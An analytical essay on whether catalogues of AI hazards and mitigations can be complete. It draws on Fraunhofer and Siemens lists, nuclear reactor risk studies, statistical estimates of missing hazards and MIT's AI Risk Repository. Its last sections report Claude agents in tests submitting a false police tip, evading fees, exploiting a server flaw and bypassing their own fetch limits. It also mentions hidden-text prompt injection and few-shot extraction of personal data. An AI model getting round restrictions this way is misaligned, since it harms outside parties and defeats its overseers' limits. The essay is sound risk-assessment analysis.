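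These lists mostly work as prompts, but a team has to explain why if it uses none of the listed fairness definitions or none of the listed performance metrics. This requirement gives less experienced teams a sensible default and discourages them from inventing a metric that makes their system look good. It may also steer teams towards a familiar metric when a new one would fit better.

The six dimensions and their 19 risk areas are also a list, and a more rigid one. A team can add risks within an area, but the catalogue has no step for adding a seventh dimension. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI may leave workers with less skilled jobs or make it unclear who is responsible for a decision, but they exclude both problems because they see them as belonging to a higher level than the catalogue. A team using the catalogue has more freedom than the Siemens team to decide what counts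 as success, but it still relies on someone else's headings when it looks for risks.

### What the catalogue doesn't cover

Poretschkin and colleagues limit the catalogue to machine learning applications and to the risks that AI creates or makes worse. They leave code quality and hardware security to existing standards. They also leave out some accidents in which the AI works correctly. For example, their functional safety chapter doesn't cover a collision in which a driverless car detects a pedestrian in time but its braking distance is too long. A company therefore needs other assessments as well before it can call the whole product safe.

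The catalogue also assumes that an application contains only one AI component, though a group of models whose outputs are combined into one result can count as a single model. An assessor can use it to examine several components separately, but it doesn't cover how they interact, so each could pass its own assessment while the whole application misses its target. Suppose the car factory added a second network that decides whether each defect is serious enough to repair. If each network catches 95% of the defects it should, and their errors are independent, together they catch only about 90% of serious defects. The second network may do even worse if it was trained on clear photographs and now receives images that the first one flagged in dim light.

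A system can receive a positive assessment before it goes into operation. At that stage, the assessor mainly considers whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient. Only an assessment during operation can establish whether the monitoring is actually happening.

### Applications built on foundation models

The catalogue dates from before ChatGPT, when developers usually trained a model for one task. Many developers now start with a foundation model, which a provider has trained on very large amounts of data and which can do many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) applies the catalogue's method to applications built on these models. This white paper is also from Fraunhofer IAIS and shares several authors with the catalogue.

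Their main claim is that nobody can show a foundation model to be trustworthy in general, only a particular application of it. One reason is that the model can do an open-ended number of tasks, so no collection of test results could cover them all. Another is that the right balance between fairness, accuracy and privacy depends on the use. The risks also depend on the use. The same ability to recognise people in camera images could help control a porch light or a driverless train, but missing a person is far more dangerous with the train.

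Mock and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Define the application's task and its operational design domain.
2. Analyse the risks and choose metrics and target values.
3. Select a foundation model that suits those targets.
4. Select data for development and testing.
5. Develop and test the application.
6. Monitor its quality during operation.

The first two steps follow the catalogue closely, but the third is new. The developer doesn't build the model and usually can't see its training data, so the developer has to compare the models on offer. Mock and colleagues suggest using public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for qualities such as factual accuracy, fairness and the tendency to produce toxic text. Providers have often taken precautions, but the developer still has to check whether those precautions are enough for its application.

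Mock and colleagues give the example of software that extracts information from job applications. It has to treat applicants fairly and keep their data private. It also mustn't invent qualifications, which is a new concern because foundation models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. Measures that improve fairness or privacy can make the software less accurate. Mock and colleagues propose combining the metrics into a weighted sum, with weights that reflect the application's risks. On its own, this sum would let excellent accuracy make up for serious unfairness, but their method also sets a minimum target for every identified risk. The sum is therefore best used to choose between models that meet all the minimums.

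Language models add other risks to the catalogue's six dimensions. Under autonomy, people may trust a confident-sounding chatbot too much or lose skills they no longer practise. Under transparency, a model may invent a reason for its answer. Under security, an attacker may slip instructions into the text that the model reads, as in the example of hidden text in a CV. Under data protection, the model may reveal personal details from its training data. The dimensions were evidently broad enough to cover these risks, but the specific risks listed under them needed updating within three years.

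A developer can sometimes get a foundation model to do a task by describing it, without further training, but still needs test cases with known correct answers to find out how well the description works. If the developer does train the model further, it also has to check the training data, because even a small biased set can make the finished application discriminate.

The method seems best suited to applications with a narrow purpose. Mock and colleagues say it is practically impossible to describe all the inputs that a foundation model might receive, so they assess the application instead. That works for software that reads job applications, where the developer can describe the documents and the correct answers. It works much less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot is almost as open-ended as the model.

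The assumption of a single AI component is also harder to maintain. Mock and colleagues describe applications that search the internet, query databases, call other foundation models or send emails while running. They count access to external systems as a reliability risk and call for safeguards during operation. But if one model acts on another's mistake, the harm comes from the interaction between components, which the original catalogue leaves out.

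## Can a list of AI hazards be complete in principle?

The Siemens researchers and Poretschkin and colleagues both admit that their lists have gaps. Whether longer lists could close those gaps depends on how detailed the entries need to be. Entries that are vague enough can easily cover every hazard, but a list detailed enough for an assessor to know where to look can't cover every hazard of every AI system. It can come much closer for a single system with a narrow job, and there are ways to estimate how much is still missing.

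### The argument over nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers had this argument in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. The study team worked out sequences of failures that could end in a melted core. Critics objected that the team could never have thought of every sequence.

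Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took up that objection. They define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s therefore comes with a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In the hiring example, one scenario is that the system rejects qualified women because it learned from a lopsided record. The scenario's likelihood might be the chance of this happening within a year, and its consequence the number of women who lose an interview. Kaplan and Garrick keep the two numbers separate because their product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Risk analysts still use this definition, for example in a paper from the Hoover Institution.

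If risk is a set of scenarios, a missing scenario makes the answer wrong, however carefully the analysts treated the others. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase critics as saying that the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no analysis deserves trust. They agree that no analysis can list every scenario, but they don't think this counts against building reactors, because the risk analysis of whatever a country builds instead would also be incomplete. Similarly, a company that gives up its CV-screening system has to rely on recruiters, and nobody has a full list of what can go wrong with them either.

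Their remedy is to add one more category, sₙ₊₁, for every scenario that isn't on the list, which makes the list "logically complete". They concede that this looks like a trick, but it replaces a vague worry with a question about probability, and there is always some evidence on that question. No scenario in this category has happened yet, because the analysts would have added it to the list if it had. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, then determines how much that record should change the category's probability.

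A record with no unlisted accidents is only limited evidence that such accidents are rare. If they happen at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−rT). The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years by 1978, according to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). If unlisted accidents happened once in 100 reactor-years, a clean record that long would have had only a 5% chance, so the record is good evidence against that rate. If they happened once in 3,000 reactor-years, the chance would have been 90%, so the record is almost no evidence against that rate. The record also gives no information about x, since nobody can state the consequences of an accident they haven't imagined.

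The commission asked Lewis and six colleagues to review the 1975 study. They found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense", because a real reactor allows perhaps billions of paths from a first failure to a final outcome. They thought the better test was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk, so a list could omit many scenarios and still be good enough. They counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

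The group couldn't agree on whether the study had passed. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up", and Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be that confident about such a complex machine. The group was also unconvinced by the study's finding that fires and earthquakes added negligible risk.

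Six months later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped and the operators misread what was happening. The 1975 study had already listed small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Listing them could help only if somebody acted on the list, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect the importance of these risks.

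### Coverage against detail

Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario such as "pipe break" is really a category that includes breaks of many kinds and sizes. A list with broader categories can therefore be shorter and cover more.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which is close to one extreme. The taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Those three questions give eight classes, and nearly every risk belongs in one of them. The lopsided hiring record and a mislabelled X-ray both go under "human, unintentional, before deployment". The classes are useful for sorting known risks, but they give an assessor very little help in finding more.

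Khlaaf (2023) makes the same complaint in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* about a list of "hazard sources" for language models that write code. The list comes from a framework Khlaaf helped write, and includes "application" and "system design", which Khlaaf now considers too general to lead anyone systematically to a hazard.

The other extreme is an entry such as "applicants hide instructions in white text on a white page". An assessor can test for that in an afternoon, but the entry doesn't cover instructions in the file's metadata or on a portfolio website that the system opens. The author can add those two, but there will be other variations. A moderately specific entry, "text in the input that the system treats as an instruction", covers all three and is still possible to test, provided the assessor can think of the variations. If the author of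 the list doesn't supply the detail, the assessor must. The fair test of completeness is then whether every serious hazard has an entry that would lead a competent assessor to it, so the result depends on the assessor's expertise.

Authors also disagree about what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines safety cases for the most advanced models, uses the example of goal misspecification, where developers give a system an objective that differs from what they want. Safety researchers have long treated this as a hazard. The paper asks whether it is always one, or only when the system is superintelligent and deliberately scheming. Two careful authors who answer differently will write different lists, and each could call the other's incomplete.

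### Does the variety of AI rule out a full list?

Poretschkin and colleagues admit gaps in their own catalogue and also write that the threats to AI applications and the possible mitigations "cannot be mapped out fully", because the applications are so varied and because threats and mitigations keep developing. They see this as a difference between AI and conventional functional safety and IT security. They also point out that mitigations depend on a system's technology, which is a third reason. They give little argument for these claims, and some of their reasons are better than others.

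The variety of AI applications is a weaker reason than it seems for thinking that no list of hazards can be complete. Wrong labels can spoil a CV screener, a paint inspection system or a cancer test. Mostly the likelihood and the consequences differ between applications, so a list of harms would have to be far longer than a list of causes. Still, some causes are specific to one application. In the paint example, dim light changed the reflections on black car bodies, and no author of a general list would think of that. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk and notes a growing body of work on particular sectors and technologies. This suggests that people find the general lists insufficient, but it doesn't show how many hazards there are, because the 74 frameworks may largely repeat one another.

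Hazards also vary by technique. The Fraunhofer catalogue covers both decision trees and neural networks. An expert can read a small decision tree branch by branch, so the hazard of an untraceable result hardly arises, and a decision tree can't obey an instruction hidden in a CV. Developers use a limited number of techniques at any one time, though, and each developer knows which one is in the product, so an author could write a separate list for each technique. The variety of techniques is therefore a reason to have several lists, but it doesn't settle whether each of them could be complete.

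Change over time is the strongest of the three. In 2015 nobody would have listed hidden instructions as a hazard of CV screening, because screening software did not take instructions from the documents it read. An author would more or less have to invent a future technique before describing its hazards in useful detail. Attackers make this worse, since they can read a published list and try something that isn't on it.

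The catalogue partly addresses this. Five of its six dimensions include a "control of dynamics" risk area, where the developer plans for changed conditions and, under security, for new threats and safeguards that stop working. This resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but it also requires someone to keep monitoring.

The contrast with conventional IT security seems overstated. Security specialists also face attacks that nobody had thought of a year earlier, and they respond by revising their lists. AI developers can do the same, but then a list can be complete only as of a certain date and for a certain kind of system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore asks that a risk register (the record of the risks a team has identified) state its scope, assumptions, methods and changes between versions. Readers can then at least see which systems the register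 was meant to cover.

### Hazards in combination

A list that included every individual hazard would still omit most combinations of them. The 24 hazards on the Siemens list form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. At half an hour each, a team would need 138 hours to assess the pairs and another 1,012 for the triples. Most combinations are harmless, but it is hard to know which ones without checking. The paint inspection system worked on black paint in good light and on other colours in dim light, and failed only on black paint in dim light.

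*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls behaviour an "unknown unknown" when a complex combination of factors triggers it and there was no earlier sign of it. The paper recommends exploratory testing, in which testers adapt as they learn, because a fixed set of test cases won't reveal such behaviour. An "unknown known" is a risk that another field has documented but AI testers have overlooked. Longer lists are a good remedy for unknown knowns because the hazards they need to include are already documented.

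Reactor analysts use fault trees and event trees to deal with combinations of failures. In a fault tree, they trace back from an accident through the failures that could cause it, and in an event tree, they trace forward from one failure. Lewis and colleagues thought the method could handle several failures at once, and noted that the 1975 study had found some important cases. The analysts followed the connections in the plant and dropped the paths that were too unlikely to matter, so they didn't have to write out billions of them.

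This is hard to do inside a neural network. Reactor engineers have diagrams showing which pump feeds which pipe, but AI developers have no comparable diagram of how a trained network gets from a CV to a rejection. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a model determines how it learns, not what it learns. Developers can draw trees for the software and people around the model, but they mostly have to test the model itself to find bad combinations.

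### The case for a list that is good enough

A defender of general lists could answer that although AI systems can do harm in endless ways, most failures begin at one of the few development steps these systems share. This answers the argument from varied applications better than the argument from change. A company that builds its CV screener on a foundation model may never collect training data or train a model, but it can make a new kind of mistake in how it words its instructions to the model. The answer also faces the trade-off between coverage and detail. "Something is wrong with the data" is one of only a few classes, but there is no obvious limit to the ways in which data can be wrong.

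Mature industries are better evidence that an incomplete list can still be useful. Machine builders manage with ISO's non-exhaustive tables of hazards. Despite their many criticisms of the Reactor Safety Study, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the regulator use the study's method more widely. A history from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the study "a watershed event" for risk assessment in the industry.

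But reactor designs stay much the same for decades, and operators of similar plants can pool their failure records, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. Lewis and colleagues' test also requires an estimate of the total risk, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the missing part is small. Khlaaf argues that developers can't yet quantify the failures of machine learning models as engineers do for control equipment. AI developers can therefore accept incomplete lists, as the nuclear industry does, but they don't yet have its means of checking that the omissions are minor.

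The most promising reply is to list the hazards of a particular system under stated conditions, rather than seek one list for all AI.

### Assessing one operational domain at a time

Khlaaf's proposal, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, takes the idea of an operational design domain from driverless cars, where the domain might be motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe there may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf also notes that aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable without a defined domain, because the model has too many possible uses.

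To describe a domain, the assessors use five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those who label data or check outputs
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm arises or spreads
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, computing power and staff

The assessors specify the application and decide whether they are examining the design, the code or the system in operation. They then go through the categories and ask what hazards could arise where the categories intersect. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier. The hazard is that the training images leave out some groups of patients, and the trigger is the classifier's use on a patient who isn't white. The vector is the training data, the characteristic is race, and the likely effect is that the classifier classifies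 a cancer as benign. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence. After rating the hazards, the assessors mitigate them and reassess, as in the Siemens procedure.

In another example, a worker labels hateful material about their own gender identity and suffers lasting distress. An assessor who looked only at the model's outputs would miss this harm because it occurs before the model is finished. The category for people prompts the assessor to consider it.

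The narrower domain reduces the search but still leaves a lot to check. Counting only main headings, Khlaaf's scheme names 17 areas of application, eight kinds of people, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 108,528 combinations. Fixing the application reduces them to 6,384. Many of these are meaningless, and an experienced team would skip most of them, but it could misjudge which ones to skip. The categories may also be incomplete, since Khlaaf calls them a baseline and invites others to extend them. Khlaaf advises against relying on hazard analysis alone.

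The domain works best when somebody can enforce its limits. The car factory could enforce them with its light meter. The hiring company can refuse applications in languages it hasn't tested, but it can't so easily exclude dishonest applicants, because their CVs look like everyone else's. Those applicants are therefore inside the domain, and the team has to think of the tricks they might use.

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. This works for a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient notes, and it matches the Fraunhofer advice to assess applications of foundation models one by one. It works less well for the company that sells the model, because users choose what to do with a chatbot, often without telling anyone. The company must either define a domain that includes nearly everything or leave much of the actual use out of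 the assessment.

Some hazards also don't belong to any intended use. If a model can help someone plan an attack, neither the hospital's assessment nor anyone else's will cover that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that current approaches to the hazards of frontier models focus on what the models are capable of, which seems the right way to look for this kind of hazard. A provider probably needs an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities as well as one for each major use. Khlaaf is right that evaluating a model for every conceivable task is hopeless, but that doesn't mean the hazards left over after these separate assessments are small.

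### Estimating what a list leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick ask what probability to assign to the "other" category. Two simple statistical methods help with such questions. The figures below are illustrative.

Biologists use the first method, capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose two teams search the same AI system for hazards without talking to each other. One finds 24 and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If those 24 are a fair sample of all the hazards, the second team found about half of everything. It found 30, so there should be about 60 in total:

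24 × 30 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 different hazards, which leaves about 18 of the estimated 60 unfound. The estimate is rough. If the teams had 10 hazards in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 72, and with 14 it would be about 51.

The larger problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Anyone who examines a hiring system will think of biased data, so both teams will list it. Suppose eight of the hazards are this obvious. Without them, the first team found 16 hazards and the second found 22, with four in common. The second team therefore found a quarter of the first team's harder hazards, compared with half of that team's full list. The estimate for the harder hazards is 16 × 22 / 4 = 88, and adding the eight obvious ones gives a total of 96. The estimated number of unfound hazards rises from 18 to 54. Hazards that everyone finds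 increase the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are and the first estimate too low.

The overlap also rises if both teams start from the same published checklist, so they should work without one. It falls if one team consists of lawyers and the other of engineers, and the estimate may then be too high. Someone also has to decide whether "biased data" and "too few women in the data" are the same hazard, and that decision changes the result. A hazard that neither team could have recognised doesn't affect the figures.

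The second method, Good-Turing estimation, is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses past incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will involve a new kind of hazard. Suppose a company sorts 200 incident reports about its system by the kind of hazard responsible. Some kinds appear dozens of times, but 14 appear exactly once. The chance that the next report involves a new kind is then about 14/200, or 7%.

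The reason is that any of the 200 reports could have been the last to arrive. That report would have described a new kind of hazard only if no other report shared its hazard, which is true of 14 of the 200, or 7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten reports is slightly better than even, and a company with that result has good reason to keep looking. If only one kind had appeared exactly once, the chance would be 0.5% per report, and the search for common hazards would be nearly finished.

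The 7% is a share of future reports, so it could come from one unseen kind of hazard or from hundreds. It holds only while reports keep coming from the same sort of system and use, which a new model or a new group of customers can change suddenly. It also leaves out harm that nobody reports, and someone the system wrongly rejects usually has no way of knowing that it made a mistake. Finally, the method counts incidents without weighting them by severity. A hazard behind one report in 10,000 would probably not appear among the first 200, even if it were the only one that could kill somebody.

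## How much do existing lists of AI hazards cover?

Capture-recapture and incident counts estimate what is missing from one system's hazard list. For published lists, a more direct method is to collect them and see what each one leaves out that others include. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) did this with 74 documents and found that the average document covered about a third of the topics in the collection. The repository is a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. They call its entries "risks", whether these are causes of harm or the harms themselves.

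### How the researchers found and sorted the lists

In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers. They also followed citations and asked experts what was missing, finding 17,288 records in all. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from the reader's choices and moves promising records to the front. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, leaving 9,343 unscreened.

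This shortcut nearly made the team miss an important paper. The team already knew of four papers that the search had to find, and the software had placed one of them several thousand records down the queue. A different model brought it up within two records. The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

Experts and members of the public have since suggested more documents. By March 2025 the team had accepted 22 of 44 suggestions, bringing the total to 65. By December it had accepted nine of another 78, bringing the total to 74. The lower acceptance rate may mean that the repository already holds most of the general lists, or only that later suggestions were less suitable.

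The team included only general documents in English. It excluded lists that cover a single sector, a single kind of risk or a very specific tool. It also excluded documents that focus on sources of risk, which might rule out a list of root causes like the one from Siemens. The results therefore apply better to lists of harms than to lists of causes.

The team copied every category and subcategory from each document in its original wording and sorted the resulting 1,725 entries with two taxonomies. They built each taxonomy by taking an existing one, trying to place the entries in it, revising it where they didn't fit, and trying again. The causal taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways AI could become dangerous. An AI system causes the harm in 42% of entries and people cause it in 38%. More entries concern the time after deployment (62%) than before it (13%).

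The second taxonomy sorts entries by type of hazard or harm. It started from six areas that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2022 for language models. Many entries did not fit these areas, especially those about failures of the AI system itself, attacks on it, and competition between developers. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | One of them |
|---|---|---|
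| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Decline in the quality of employment |
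| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

### What the average list leaves out

The 74 documents in the March 2026 version covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains each. The narrowest covered one and the broadest covered 20. More than three quarters of the documents dealt with AI system safety, and a similar share dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only about five documents (7%) mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and two (3%) mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

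Combining a few lists can still leave hazards out. A developer who picked five of these documents at random would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one that mentions multi-agent risks, and one who picked ten would have a slightly better than even chance.

But some of the gaps are deliberate. Thirteen of the documents deal with large language models and ten with generative AI, and their authors had no reason to cover every other kind of system. An author may also leave out AI welfare after deciding that current systems can't be harmed. The average combines lists that tried to cover everything with lists that didn't, so it can't show how far the first group fell short.

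The coding also makes short lists look narrower than they are. Slattery and colleagues put each entry in only the best-fitting subdomain, even if it fits several. A list of five very broad entries can therefore score at most five out of 24, although a good assessor might find most of the 24 subdomains by thinking those entries through.

Two other features of the method make coverage look better than it is. First, the 24 subdomains come from the same published lists that they are used to measure, so a hazard that none of the lists names is unlikely to have its own subdomain, and a framework could cover all 24 and still miss it. Second, a framework gets credit for a subdomain if it has just one entry there. A sentence about AI being unreliable in unusual conditions would count as covering "lack of capability or robustness", but it wouldn't lead the car factory to test black paint in dim light.

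One person coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. A difference between scores of seven and eight therefore means little, though the spread from one to 20 is too wide to be explained by inconsistent coding.

The total of 1,725 is even harder to interpret because it includes repeated entries. Slattery and colleagues at one point call the entries "distinct risks", but they copied them from each document separately. Ten documents that each have a privacy heading with an item for leaked personal data under it would contribute 20 entries. The total also includes 87 entries that the team later discarded from the causal coding because they didn't fit its definition of a risk. Removing the duplicates would take judgment, because authors use the same word for different things. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its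 training data or a government watching its citizens. The total is a fair measure of how much people have written about AI risk, but it isn't a usable estimate of how many hazards exist.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. That seems reasonable, since together they cover more than any of the lists they were drawn from. But the repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact, and most of its subdomains describe effects. The company with the CV-screening system would find "unequal performance across groups" on the list, but it would still have to discover for itself that its record of past hires was lopsided.

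### Longer lists and finer entries

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes two other large lists that differ from the repository in where their entries come from and how they are organised. AIR 2024 contains 314 types of risk taken from regulations and company policies, so it should be good at covering what somebody has already decided to restrict, but slower to include anything new. IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by stage of the system's life cycle, as the Siemens list does.

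The lists differ in their level of detail, as their entries on leaking personal data show. MIT's repository has one subdomain for obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information. IBM's atlas has an entry for "revealing personal information in output", which is much closer to something an assessor can test. AIR 2024 has a clause on personally identifiable information.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Eticas, divide leaks further by how they happen. A model may repeat personal data that it memorised in training, reveal data that a user entered, or mix up the data of different customers. Eticas has developed tests for the first two, and its taxonomy still lists the third, so readers can see that a test is missing.

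Even at this level, two assessors can cover the same entry and reach opposite conclusions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers tried to extract email addresses they had put in the model's input. The model output none of the addresses when testers simply asked for them, 51% after they showed it one example of a model giving an address away, and 84% after three examples. An assessor who only asked would have marked the hazard as absent. Eticas has an interest in arguing that a list is not enough because it sells audits, but the benchmark figures support the point.

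### Testing older lists against the incidents of 2026

One way to test an older hazard list is to take a recent incident and ask whether the list would have led a competent assessor to it. This is a better test than counting topics, which can't show whether a list would have helped with a hazard its authors had never seen.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides suitable cases. Claude models working as agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, took four kinds of action that Anthropic had not intended, some of them on websites of US government agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that one case involved a university's server and another a state agency's database that charges a fee.

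The best-documented case happened in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this from Anthropic in October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

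The Siemens list of 2023 has entries that fit some of this behaviour.

| What Claude did | Nearest entries in the 2023 list | Would they lead an assessor there? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain; inappropriate degree of automation | Probably |
| Got around a token or a fee to reach data | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Possibly |
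| Used a flaw in software to run commands on a server | Inappropriate degree of automation | Probably not |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages | Inappropriate degree of automation | Probably not |

The list works well in the case of the form. "Randomly selected web pages" is an operational design domain with no boundary, and an assessor who asked which pages should be off limits would soon have thought of police websites. The entry on automation would also lead an assessor to ask whether a person should approve a form before the model sends it.

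The entry on performance requirements calls for metrics that capture what the system is meant to do. According to Anthropic, most of the cases involved "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. If a team counts only completed tasks, a model that dodges a fee scores better than one that stops and reports the problem. The entry doesn't mention restrictions, but a careful assessor might have noticed this flaw in the metric.

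The list does not specifically cover the last two rows. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that highly automated applications "may exhibit unexpected behaviour", but this includes breaking into a server only because it is broad enough to include almost anything. The only attack on their list, data poisoning, targets the AI system itself, and no entry prompts an assessor to ask whether that system might attack somebody else's. Claude is a deep neural network, the technique they mainly had in mind, so the technique does not explain the gap. The power-grid detector could only report a fault to an operator, whereas Claude could act on other people's computers.

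The Fraunhofer catalogue of 2021 would probably have done about as well. The question in its AI profile about where a system should not be used is relevant to the police form, and so is its dimension for autonomy and control. But a team could easily have given an internal test a low rating for autonomy and control and skipped that dimension. Under security, the catalogue covers attacks on the system, as the Siemens list does. The catalogue is limited to one AI component, but that hardly matters here, because a single model seems to have acted in each case.

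Both lists also describe testing as when a team discovers hazards, but here the tests themselves affected outsiders. The lists also look better in hindsight, because a reader who already knows about a false police tip can easily connect it with "degree of automation", while an assessor in 2023 would have had 23 other entries to consider.

The novelty of AI agents doesn't fully explain the gaps. Yampolskiy's classification already had a class in 2016 for dangers that originate in the AI system itself, so both industrial lists could have included one. But a class that broad would not have led anyone to check for link-shortening services. Two subdomains in MIT's current taxonomy are more useful. One covers AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and gives reward hacking (getting a good score without doing what the developer wanted) as an example. The other covers dangerous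 capabilities, including cyberattacks. Together they would give an assessor a reason to test whether a model breaks into a server when that is the easiest way to finish a task.

Few lists yet have categories specifically for agents. MIT's subdomain for multi-agent risks covers AI systems that interact with each other, so it doesn't fit these cases. Galdon Clavell and colleagues made agentic AI one of their ten main categories, and they point out that the major regulations predate such systems. They published that version in July 2026, the same month Claude sent its tip to the police.

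Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts of past runs. Rijo reports that the company first searched for incidents as severe as the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September, found none, and then widened the search to anything a model had done to real websites or systems without the company intending it. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody outside the company can tell how much testing an assessor would have needed, even with the right entry on their hazard list. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 1,000, the assessor would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

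## Can mitigations be fixed in a catalogue?

After discovering that Claude had filled in the tip form on a police website, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal tests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) had already listed the milder option of letting an AI system only read web pages during training, for example by blocking its access to web forms. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests and internal use, not in training, but a careful reader could have applied the idea to them. A catalogue of mitigations can therefore be useful, but it is much harder for one to settle in advance what each developer should do.

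### What the catalogues contain

Members of the team behind MIT's AI Risk Repository compiled a larger collection. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) gathers 831 mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. The team tried using language models to extract the entries, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted mitigations, so people extracted them instead. The team then sorted 815 of the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories.

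| Category | Mitigations | Share of all 831 | One subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Staged deployment |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reporting |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model alignment |

The most common subcategory is testing and auditing, with 127 mitigations (15%), just ahead of risk management with 125. Only nine concern model alignment, meaning technical methods for making a system follow human values and intentions. Saeri and colleagues warn that these counts don't measure how important a mitigation is or how many companies use it. The documents mostly cover the most capable general-purpose models, so they would be less useful to the car factory than to a large AI developer.

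The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues also covers general-purpose AI. The MIT team counted 83 mitigations in it. Gipiškis and colleagues describe each one near the hazards it relates to. They wrote the entries so that people who draft standards could copy them directly, and they put the catalogue in the public domain. Developers can use its hazards as a checklist, which makes them less likely to overlook one, but Gipiškis and colleagues call the list a starting point and say it isn't exhaustive.

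Gipiškis and colleagues are even more careful about mitigations. Each entry explains what a mitigation is and deliberately leaves out whether or when to use it. The label "experimental" marks mitigations whose drawbacks researchers don't yet understand well. Developers then have to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Gipiškis and colleagues consider arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI. They don't expect developers of new kinds of AI to be able to look up an approved threshold in a standard, as engineers in a mature field may be able to do.

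### Sorting mitigations is not testing them

Saeri and colleagues repeatedly revised the MIT taxonomy to fit the mitigations, much as the risk repository's team did with its own taxonomies. The taxonomy has a place for 98% of the mitigations, but this is therefore weak evidence that it is nearly complete. The 16 left over include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into specific actions.

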